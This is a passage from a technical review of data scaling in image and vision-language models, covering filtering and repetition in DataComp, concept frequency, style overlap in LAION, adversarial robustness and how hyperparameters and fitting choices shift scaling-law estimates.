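Here b is the exponent on the first pass and bⱼ the exponent on pass j. The half-life τ is the number of further passes after which the exponent has halved. If nⱼ is the number of samples seen by the end of pass j, the error after k passes is

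E = a·n₁^(−b₁)·(n₂/n₁)^(−b₂)·…·(nₖ/nₖ₋₁)^(−bₖ) + c

If the exponent never shrank, the product would collapse to a·nₖ^(−b) + c, the standard formula applied to samples seen.

They used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and ranked the pairs by a version of the CLIP score that ignores text printed in the image. They then trained models on separate slices of about 12.8 million pairs each and fitted the law to the models' ImageNet error.

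| Slice of the ranking | Exponent b | Half-life τ |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.18 | 4.36 passes |
| 10% to 20% | 0.15 | 4.27 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.12 | 3.00 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.10 | 1.55 |

On the fifth pass, the exponent of the best slice has fallen to 0.095, below the worst slice's exponent on its first pass. At that point, fresh images of lower quality are worth more than another pass over the good ones. The formula also implies that training on the best slice forever would be worth only as much as a single pass over about 4.6 times as many images of the same quality. For the worst slice, the limit is about 2.1 times as many.

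This explains why filtering can help in a short training run but hurt in a longer one. LAION's filtering rule keeps about 10% of a pool of 128 million images. After 128 million samples seen, a B/32 network trained on this subset scored 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tasks, than one trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million samples, the network trained on the whole pool overtook it. By then, training had gone through the filtered subset about 35 times and the full pool between three and four times.

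Goyal and colleagues can also predict the results of combined slices without training on them. They average the slices' current exponents and multiply each half-life by the number of slices. The half-life grows because CLIP training compares each image with other pairs' captions, so doubling the pool quadruples the number of possible comparisons. They predicted that the top 10% would work best up to about 100 million samples seen, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% after that. When they trained models on the combinations, the results were close to the predicted curves.

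Sorscher and colleagues recommend pruning harder as the pool grows, and Goyal and colleagues recommend filtering less as training gets longer. Both can be right, because a larger pool contains enough good images to survive a strict filter, while a longer run on a fixed pool repeats the good images until they become less useful.

The crossing at 450 million samples may not hold in general, because Goyal and colleagues trained their own models with only one batch size and one pool size. Their theory also implies that repetition does less harm in larger pools. In the DataComp results, LAION's rule was still 3.2 points ahead of no filtering on ImageNet after ten passes over 1.3 billion pairs. Even if the crossing came after the same 35 passes in that larger pool, it would come at about 45 billion samples.

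### How often a concept appears

An image-text pair's quality score does not depend on which concepts it shows, so a dataset can be full of excellent photographs and still contain hardly any of wormsnakes. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in its training data.

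"No 'Zero-Shot' Without Exponential Data" (2024) listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, mostly class names and nouns from captions. It then counted the training pairs for each concept in CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics, which range from about 3 million to 400 million pairs. A pair counted only if the word appeared in the caption and an image-tagging model also found the concept in the picture. The paper tested 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators trained on these datasets.

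For every CLIP model, average accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of concept frequency, as Sun and colleagues found for detection scores and dataset size. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pairs of a concept raises accuracy by 10 points, the next 10 points require 90,000 more pairs. Retrieval scores and the generators' image scores followed similar trends.

Models may do well on frequent concepts because the training set contains near-copies of the test images. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair version of LAION and trained a new model. Its accuracy fell substantially, but the line relating accuracy to concept frequency remained. The line also remained for models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs, which have a very different mix of concepts.

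Neither control changes the frequency of one concept while holding everything else fixed. Some of the slope may reflect difficulty, because rare concepts may also be harder to recognize. A tropical kingbird would be difficult to tell from similar birds even with many examples. The plots also average many concepts together, so they are weak evidence of how much a particular concept would gain from more images.

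The prospects for rare classes are still poor. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. Collecting data from another website may not help much, because concept frequencies were strongly correlated across the four datasets used for CLIP (0.63 to 0.97). Collecting 100 times as many examples of a concept through ordinary web crawling takes a dataset about 100 times as large. If the concept has 1,000 examples, a targeted search would need to find only 99,000 more.

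Udandarao and colleagues also built "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 images covering 290 of the rarest concepts. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap seems to narrow as models improve.

### Near-copies and shared styles

Unlike ImageNet's training set, LAION contains millions of sketches and other drawings. A CLIP model that does well on sketches may have learned to handle unfamiliar images, or it may have seen a lot of sketches.

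Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing the LAION images most similar to the test images. For each test image, they used a CLIP model's features to measure its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that was more similar. This left LAION no more similar to the test set than ImageNet was. They also added ImageNet's training images to the remaining LAION data, so that each test image had the same nearest neighbour in both datasets.

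| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | Sketch | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION (200 million) plus ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 44.0% |
| Without close matches to Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 44.1% |
| Without close matches to six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 44.4% |

The linear trend for ImageNet models predicts about 14% accuracy on sketches at this level of ImageNet accuracy. The CLIP model scored about 36 points above that before the deletion and about 31 points above it afterwards, so close matches account for only a small part of its effective robustness on sketches.

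However, many other sketches remained in the data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the team removed similar sketches of dogs but not sketches of cats. They described this as an open question.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues answered it a year later with *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They found that at least 11 million renditions (sketches, paintings and other graphics) had survived the earlier deletion. This time they removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand to build classifiers that separate photographs from renditions, and kept only images classified with very high confidence. This gave 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions. They also removed images of the wrong style from the test sets.

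The next table gives average accuracy on these cleaned test sets for CLIP models trained on 57 million pairs.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| The same, with 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION pairs | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions restored it and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than one point. This replacement is the most convincing part of the experiment because the classifiers had also removed many ambiguous images, such as collages, yet bringing back only renditions was enough to recover the lost accuracy.

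Effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R also fell sharply, to a level Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe as similar to that of models trained on ImageNet. The 2023 result now looks like an effect of the millions of renditions left in the data. This supports Nguyen and colleagues' guess that models trained on Shutterstock images do well on sketches because the site sells so many drawings.

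As the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, models trained only on photographs stayed at about 40% of the rendition accuracy of models trained on ordinary LAION data. Adding photographs did help a little, since a model trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy, but adding renditions helped far more.

On ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2, which consist mostly of photographs, models trained on LAION-Natural were as robust as those trained on ordinary LAION. Any advantage that LAION has over ImageNet on these sets must therefore come from something other than shared style, perhaps from more varied photographs.

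### One hundred billion pairs

If rare concepts need far more data, they should benefit most from the largest datasets. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP-style models on 100 billion web pairs and on random subsets of 1 and 10 billion. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality or language. Every model processed 100 billion samples, so models trained on the smallest set saw each pair 100 times, while those trained on the largest saw each pair once. The table shows errors for their largest network, an H/14.

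| Task | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding an image's caption | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Dollar Street, where a photo was taken | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE, where a photo was taken | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
| Dollar Street, household objects | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Landmarks from around the world | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |

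The last tenfold increase in data removed less than 3% of the ImageNet errors, and the researchers found no significant change across all the standard tasks. Accuracy did improve significantly on tasks that test cultural diversity, such as those using Dollar Street and GeoDE, which contain photographs of everyday objects from many countries. Each tenfold increase removed about 9% of the errors in identifying where Dollar Street photographs were taken, with no sign of slowing.

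The gains were largest for guessing where a photograph was taken, after the model had seen ten labelled examples per place. Accuracy at recognizing the objects in the same photographs improved by only about a point. Retrieval also improved more in languages that are rare on the web, such as Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the data.

These results fit the idea that rare concepts need enormous datasets, but they don't fit a straight line between accuracy and log frequency. A random tenfold increase gives every concept about ten times as many examples, so on a straight line every concept would gain the same number of points each time. But ImageNet accuracy rose by 4 points and then by 0.7. The line probably flattens for common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues had noticed a slight dip at the highest frequencies in some of their plots.

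Filtering had the opposite effect to adding data. Wang and colleagues used a CLIP filter to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with 5 billion unfiltered ones. The filter helped on the standard tasks and hurt on the culturally diverse ones. A filter they trained on the multilingual data also hurt performance on the diverse tasks, so the problem isn't specific to OpenAI's CLIP.

### Curation in 2026

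Recent work tries to make filters less dependent on one fixed model. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) observes that CLIP training and CLIP filtering have the same goal of closely matching images and text. Training changes the model and keeps the data fixed, while filtering does the reverse. The paper proposes an iterative method, partly to find out whether filters work because they bring in outside knowledge or because they make better use of the existing data.

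Other methods focus on the captions. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) first selects the 70% of pairs with the best CLIP scores, then replaces phrases in their captions and measures how much this lowers the match with the image. It keeps the pairs whose match drops most, up to half of the original data. This could favour captions that describe details correctly, which an overall similarity score can miss. *TuringViT* (2026) uses fixed rules to remove poor images from DataComp-1B and LAION's 2-billion-pair set, then generates new captions for the rest.

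In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.7, writes a filter for DataComp's smallest pool, receives the score of a model trained on the result, and revises the filter. The baseline keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. Only 8.77 million of the pool's 12.8 million pairs could still be downloaded, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from 2023. Because the agent revises its filter against the same 38 tasks that determine its score, the filter can easily end up suiting those tasks better than other images.

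## 2018 to 2025: data size and robustness to altered images

In image recognition, "robustness" can also mean accuracy on altered images. Milder tests use alterations that do not depend on the model. ImageNet-C, for example, adds noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage such as heavy compression to ordinary ImageNet test images. In harsher tests, an attacker chooses a tiny change to each image to make a particular model fail.

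The usual rule lets the attacker change each pixel value by at most ε. Worst-case accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. For CIFAR-10, ε is normally 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. People often don't notice changes this small.

Researchers cannot test every permitted change to an image, so they search for one that makes the model misclassify it. They calculate how the model's loss responds to each pixel, move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cut any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeat. The search can miss harmful changes, so the measured worst-case accuracy is an upper limit on the true one. The main defence, adversarial training, runs the same search on the training images and trains the model to classify the altered versions correctly.

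### Why results for natural shifts may not carry over

Training on a web collection that includes sketches improves a model's accuracy on sketches, but the collection can't include images altered to fool that model, because those can only be made once the model exists. Each model is also tested on its own altered images, so the linear trend between accuracy on two fixed test sets need not apply. Even for ordinary corruptions, Miller and colleagues found a precise linear trend for fog but not for independent pixel noise.

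*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared the same networks after pre-training on the standard ImageNet subset, the full ImageNet collection and JFT-300M. None of the networks had adversarial training. The worst-case test allowed each pixel to change by at most one brightness step.

| Network | Test | 1.3 million images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
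|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Corruptions | 52.2% | 65.8% | 67.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Worst case | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | Corruptions | 49.3% | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | Worst case | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-101, triple width | Corruptions | 53.4% | 63.1% | 69.2% |
| ResNet-101, triple width | Worst case | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises with dataset size for all three networks. Worst-case accuracy stays below 20%, and for the smaller transformer it falls by more than half. That fall is too large to be sampling error, although the worst-case test used only 1,000 images. Six of the eight networks tested this way had higher worst-case accuracy after pre-training on 300 million images than after training on ImageNet alone. The three datasets also differ in source and labelling, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size.

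### Why worst-case accuracy needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that worst-case accuracy can require far more training images than ordinary accuracy. Their Gaussian model is close to the one that Nguyen and colleagues later used for data sources. An image x of class y, with d entries, is

x = y·θ + σ·z

As before, θ is the direction that separates the classes and z is random noise. The entries of θ have a typical size of 1, and the noise level σ is proportional to d^(1/4), which makes the task just easy enough to learn from a single image.

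The classifier again multiplies each training image by its label and averages the results to get its weights, w. To classify a new image, it multiplies each entry of w by the corresponding pixel and adds up the products. With one training image, each entry of w is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels in this sum, while the contributions of θ add up to about d. The error is then at most 1%.

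An attacker can stop the noise from cancelling by choosing the sign of the change separately for each entry. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. With n training images, the noise in each entry of w has a typical size of σ/√n, so the attacker can remove roughly ε·d·σ/√n from a score of about d. The classifier withstands this only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to

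ε²·√d

Schmidt and colleagues proved that this many images are enough, up to a constant factor. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d images, no learning method does much better than guessing. Images with four times as many pixels therefore need about twice as many training examples for worst-case accuracy, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The theorem does not give a scaling exponent for real networks.

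The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every entry of an image is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to withstand an attack. But a classifier that first rounds each entry back to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. The handwritten digits of MNIST are nearly black and white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed to withstand an attack. Rounding made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

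The team also trained networks on subsets of three datasets. For each subset size, they tried several network sizes and strengths of training attack and kept the best result. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than worst-case accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified altered training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of altered test images right, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. This is overfitting, which more data should reduce.

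However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in simple models like these, extra data can widen the difference in error on unaltered images between adversarial and ordinary training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can even make an adversarially trained model worse on unaltered images.

### Unlabelled images

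If robust models need many more images, labelling them all would be expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, showed that most of the extra images don't need human labels. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

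In the Gaussian model, the guessed labels are right more often than wrong, so averaging the images still recovers the direction θ. Carmon and colleagues proved that the method needs only as many true labels as ordinary accuracy does, so the additional images required for robustness can all be unlabelled.

"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" (2019) added 500,000 pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones. The new pictures came from the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and a classifier selected those that seemed to fit the ten classes. Worst-case accuracy on altered pictures rose to 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier model trained without extra data. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%, so the gap between the two shrank only from 29.5 points to 27.2.

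The gain depended on adversarial training. A model trained without it on the same 550,000 pictures scored 96.4% on unaltered pictures and 0% in the worst case.

The 531,000 extra images in the house-number dataset have known labels, which allowed a direct test of how much labels add. Worst-case accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with guessed labels and 86.4% with true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly found that, on standard datasets such as CIFAR-10, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

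Carmon and colleagues found that 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the gain of 500,000, but warned that problems with hyperparameter tuning made the trend hard to judge. Their result is good evidence that extra images improve robustness, but weak evidence of how quickly it improves as more are added. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings in which unlabelled images from a different source improve worst-case accuracy more than images from the original one.

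### Scaling laws for adversarial training

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the trend over a much wider range. They call their results the first scaling laws for adversarial training, although they cite a smaller study from about the same time. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images that imitate CIFAR-10. Almost every image appeared only once in training, so the number of images seen was nearly equal to the training set size.

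They also varied the quality of the pictures, using seven versions of the generators. They measured quality by FID, a score that compares generated images with real ones and is zero for a perfect match. With F for this score, M for the number of parameters and D for the number of images, one of their laws is

L = A·M^(−α) + B·(1 + F)^ζ·D^(−β) + E·(1 + F)^κ

L is a loss that combines performance on altered and unaltered images. The formula is the sum that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, except that image quality changes both the data term and the floor. The fitted floor is 0.48 with perfect images and 0.56 with images from one of the best generators, so even with unlimited data, the model would have a higher loss if it trained on the generated images.

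Image quality also affects how best to divide extra compute between model size and data. With good images, ten times the compute is best used for about 3.6 times the parameters and 2.7 times the images. With the worst images, the figures are 5.4 and 1.9, because extra images help less.

Bartoldson and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size for different dataset sizes before fitting these laws, which reduces the bias that using the same settings for every size can cause.

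According to the scaling laws, earlier teams had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute as an earlier leading model with 267 million, raised worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.7% to 71.6%. A larger run set a record of 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It processed 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different artificial images, plus some real ones.

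The laws also predict that worst-case accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect pictures and unlimited compute. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time.

To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that the record model got wrong. On average they classified about 64% correctly, 25 percentage points less than with the unaltered versions. They judged that 727 of the altered pictures no longer matched their original label. Some had become unrecognizable, while others clearly seemed to show a different class. Without those 727, the model's worst-case accuracy would be 79.5%.

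If the three people had been right about every picture that the model got right, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. This agreement is limited support for the prediction because the attack targeted the model, not the people, and a different model would have produced different altered pictures. The ceiling is also extrapolated far beyond any training run, and fitted limits like this are often unstable. The pictures themselves are stronger evidence that a perfect score is impossible under the current rule, whatever the exact limit is.

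### Thirty-six models

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 published models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They used six groups of tests: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask laid over the image, objects moved to artificial backgrounds, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Despite the paper's title, the results are mainly about corruption and style, because none of the tests involved searching for the change to each image most likely to fool the model.

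Their measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the alteration. Averaged over the six groups, the fitted trend is

attack success rate = 55.53 − 3.16·log₁₀(D)

The rate is therefore about 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in the number of images. Over the whole range, the line falls from 36% to 23%.

The models also differ in source, training objective, architecture and size, any of which could explain part of the trend. The next table compares the headline figure with other estimates from the same study. The estimate without ImageNet-R and the estimates for pairs of similar models are calculated from the study's published scores.

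| Comparison | Fall per tenfold increase in images |
|---|---|
| All 36 models | 3.2 points |
| All 36, allowing for network size | 0.5 |
| All 36, without ImageNet-R | 1.5 |
| Models trained on web crawls only | 4.4 |
| Models trained on other data only | 4.4 |
| CLIP B/32, LAION, 413 million to 2 billion images | 2.5 |
| CLIP L/14, MetaCLIP, 400 million to 2.5 billion | 3.5 |
| BEiTv2-B, ImageNet alone or with the full collection | 5.0 |

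Larger networks tend to have larger training sets, so controlling for network size removes most of the apparent effect of data. Including ImageNet-R, a natural shift, also inflates the headline figure. On that dataset, the rate falls by 11.3 points per tenfold increase in training set size, probably because large web collections contain many paintings and drawings.

The pairs are more informative because the models in each have nearly the same architecture. In the two CLIP pairs, the type of data source is also the same, since MetaCLIP is another web collection. The attack success rate falls in all three pairs, and leaving out ImageNet-R doesn't reduce the gain in any of them. More data therefore probably helps with corruptions and masks, by an amount not far from the headline figure. But three pairs are too few to establish a scaling law, and the models may differ in how long they trained.

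The gains don't necessarily show effective robustness, because this kind of failure rate can also fall when a model moves up the linear trend between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on altered ones. In all three pairs, the model trained on more data was also more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images.

Network size has a clearer effect. The four DINOv2 models, which learn from images without labels, all trained on the same 142 million curated images. The smallest has an average attack success rate of 32.6%. The largest, with 50 times the parameters, has a rate of 10.3%, the lowest in the study. It did better than models trained on 22 billion web images, so a large dataset was not necessary for good results on these tests.

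Training on altered images can also help more than collecting new ones. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for three epochs on ImageNet, adding a faint geometric mask to half the images. Accuracy on a ten-class test with a different, much stronger mask rose from 26% to 87%. Six human volunteers averaged 93%. The improvement carried over to new shapes and rotations, but much less to masks in new colours.

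## 2022 to 2026: do accuracy trends survive a change of hyperparameters?

A model trained with bad hyperparameters usually stays on the linear trend. But if the hyperparameters suit one training set size better than another, they can change the slope of the curve of error against training set size, which can make the worse of two data sources look better.

In a hypothetical example, a developer measures the error for two sources at 1 million and 10 million images, then uses a pure power law to extrapolate to 100 million.

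| Source and settings | 1 million | 10 million | Forecast for 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good settings | 60% | 41% | 28.0% |
| B, good settings | 60% | 40% | 26.7% |
| A, bad settings at 1 million only | 66% | 41% | 25.5% |

With good settings, source B is ahead of source A both at 10 million images and in the forecast. In the last row, the settings are bad for A's smallest run but fine for its larger one. This raises the smallest run's error, which makes A's line steeper and puts A ahead in the forecast.

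### Batch size in the LAION models

Cherti and colleagues trained on up to 1,520 GPUs at once, which led them to use batches of 86,000 to 88,000 image-text pairs. They also wanted to reuse older runs with batches of 32,000 to 45,000, so they tested the effect of batch size by comparing smaller and larger batches for three networks, each trained on 400 million LAION pairs for 13 billion samples. They retuned the learning rate for the largest batches.

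| Network | Batch sizes compared | ImageNet, smaller batch | ImageNet, larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 32,000 and 86,000 | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| B/16 | 32,000 and 64,000 | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| L/14 | 38,000 and 86,000 | 72.8% | 73.0% |

The differences are only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. They could easily have been larger, because CLIP training uses the other captions in a batch as the wrong answers, so a larger batch makes the task harder. Two B/32 runs with identical settings scored 63.3% and 63.7%, so chance alone can produce a difference of about the same size. But the larger batch scored higher in all three comparisons, which suggests a small real effect.

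Increasing LAION from 80 million to 400 million pairs raised L/14's accuracy by nine points in the longest runs. A half-point error in one of the two runs would barely change the exponent b, which was measured at 0.18 and would fall between 0.17 and 0.20. The next step, to 2.3 billion pairs, raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, so the same error would put b anywhere between 0.02 and 0.04. An error of this size can't explain why the LAION curve flattens at the end, but it does make the exact slope there uncertain.

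The comparison also covers only one training length, so it doesn't test whether a setting matters more at one end of the curve than at the other, which would change the curve's slope. A batch size of 86,000 allows about 150,000 weight updates with 13 billion samples, but would allow only 116 with 10 million.

Nezhurina and colleagues found that large batches hurt their shortest runs, which processed 1.28 million samples, because such batches left too few updates. Their best CLIP models used batches of 512 in the shortest runs and 91,136 in the longest. If they had used the largest batch for every run, the shortest would have ended after 14 updates, and the fitted curve would have been far too steep.

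The best short runs also spent most of their time warming up. Processing 1.28 million samples in batches of 512 takes 2,500 updates, and the CLIP warm-up lasted for 1,500 of them. In the longest runs, it lasted for 4,000 of about 33,700. This makes the 5,000-step warm-up that Nguyen and colleagues probably used look less harmful, since it took up about a third of their shortest runs. But the published list of winning settings doesn't show whether the search included much shorter warm-ups, which might have done better.

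### A constant learning rate

Nezhurina and colleagues also made a more drastic change, replacing the cosine learning-rate schedule of their main runs with a constant rate after the warm-up. A cosine schedule has to match the length of the run, so every training length needs its own model. With a constant rate, one long run also supplies results for all the shorter lengths. They put the saving at 98% of the compute, but the GPU-hours they report for DataComp, about 1.03 million with the cosine schedule and 372,000 with the constant rate, imply a saving of about 64%.

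They then refitted their curves for ImageNet error. CLIP's exponent fell from 0.227 to 0.168, while its floor rose slightly, from 11.1% to 12.1%. MaMMUT's exponent and floor both rose sharply. The fitted curves differ from what the exponents alone suggest, which is that the constant rate makes MaMMUT improve faster with compute and CLIP more slowly. The next table gives the error calculated from the published constants, with compute in billions of operations.

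| Compute | CLIP, cosine | MaMMUT, cosine | CLIP, constant | MaMMUT, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 42.1% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 48.9% |
| 10¹¹ | 29.5% | 29.5% | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| 10¹² | 22.0% | 20.4% | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| 10¹³ | 17.6% | 15.1% | 21.8% | 22.0% |

On log-log axes, both curves become shallower at 10¹¹, with CLIP's slope going from −0.14 to −0.11 and MaMMUT's from −0.17 to −0.15. MaMMUT has a larger exponent, but its much higher floor more than cancels the effect.

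For CLIP, changing the learning-rate schedule clearly tilts the trend. The constant rate raises the fitted error by 2% at 10¹⁰, 12% at 10¹¹ and 20% at 10¹². The constant schedule takes less compute, but a developer who used it to forecast error under the usual schedule would get a nearly correct figure for a small model and one that is much too high for a large model.

The comparison between the two methods depends less on the schedule. CLIP performs better at low compute under both schedules, and MaMMUT overtakes it at about 9 × 10¹⁰ with the cosine schedule and 6 × 10¹⁰ with the constant rate. This supports the team's conclusion that the crossing lies between 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹ under either schedule.

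The constant-rate curves cross a second time at about 7.6 × 10¹², after which CLIP is ahead again. The cosine curves do not cross again, because MaMMUT has the larger exponent and the lower floor. With unlimited compute, MaMMUT would be 3.5 points ahead under the cosine fit, while CLIP would be 7.7 points ahead under the constant-rate fit.

The second crossing is probably an artefact of the fit. It lies at about five times the compute of the largest model in the team's grid, and it depends on a floor for MaMMUT that a finished MaMMUT model has already gone below. Rounding in the published constants alone could move it by about 40%. For retrieval on COCO, the constant-rate curves cross back earlier, at about 1.45 × 10¹², which is below the compute of the finished L/14 models. Among those models, MaMMUT still leads the CLIP model trained on DataComp, by 71.2% to 69.9%. MaMMUT used about a fifth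 more compute, so the comparison isn't perfectly fair, but it gives no sign that CLIP regains the lead.

Changing the task moved the first crossing much further than changing the schedule did. After fine-tuning for segmentation, MaMMUT overtakes CLIP at only about 10⁹.

Nezhurina and colleagues report fitted constants and curves for a constant learning rate only on DataComp. These fits show that a comparison of two training methods held when the learning rate schedule changed. Because they cover only one dataset, they can't show whether DataComp would still beat Re-LAION on ImageNet under a constant rate.

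### Curves that fit equally well

Some of the change in those constants may be unrelated to training. The forecasts by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed that quite different exponents can fit the same measurements almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found two curves that both fitted artificial data to within 1% of the best possible score. At 300 times the compute of the measurements, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

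Mlodozeniec and Frei also tested four sets of published results from language models. The standard way to fit a scaling law is to start a search from many initial guesses and keep the best answer. They looked for other curves that fitted at least as well. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. Part of the spread came from the search itself, because its answers scored 2% to 180% worse than the true best fit.

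An exponent can therefore change because of the starting guesses, even if nobody retrains a model. This is hard to check because many of the papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) left out basic details of how they fitted their scaling laws. For the 2017 curves of Hestness and colleagues, for example, the survey found no stated fitting method or starting guesses. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the survey also found that many laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable.

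### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The best-documented case of hyperparameters changing a scaling law comes from language models. In 2020, Kaplan and others at OpenAI estimated how to divide a compute budget C between a larger model and more text. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.88, so the amount of text should grow only slowly. Two years later, Hoffmann and others at DeepMind found C^0.5, which means model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. They used this result to train Chinchilla, which beat larger models that had used a similar amount of compute.

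Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) traced the disagreement to its causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time. This took more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters trained on OpenWebText2 (from Reddit) and RefinedWeb (from Common Crawl). The table gives the exponent for model size after each change.

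| Recipe | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tuned batch size and learning rate, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

On RefinedWeb, using ten times the compute requires 1.5 times as much text under the first recipe and 3.2 times as much under the last, so the two recipes would lead to very different plans for data collection.

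The first correction is to count the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan's formula left out. That layer accounts for a tenth of the compute in the larger models but up to nine tenths in the smallest. The other corrections are to hyperparameters. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model, so small models had to train on more text than they needed just to get past it. As a result, small models appeared to need a lot of data, and larger ones hardly any more. The fixed batch size of about half a million tokens caused a similar problem because it gave the small models only a few hundred updates.

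Shortening the warm-up and tuning the other hyperparameters each lowered the loss substantially at small compute budgets but barely changed it at larger ones. Poorly chosen hyperparameters therefore raise the loss most at the small end of the curve, where measurements take the least compute and researchers make most of them.

Learning-rate decay, by contrast, hardly changed the best split of compute between model size and data, but it lowered the loss by more as compute grew. The CLIP curves show the same pattern, with a constant learning rate doing 2% worse at small scale and 20% worse at larger scale.

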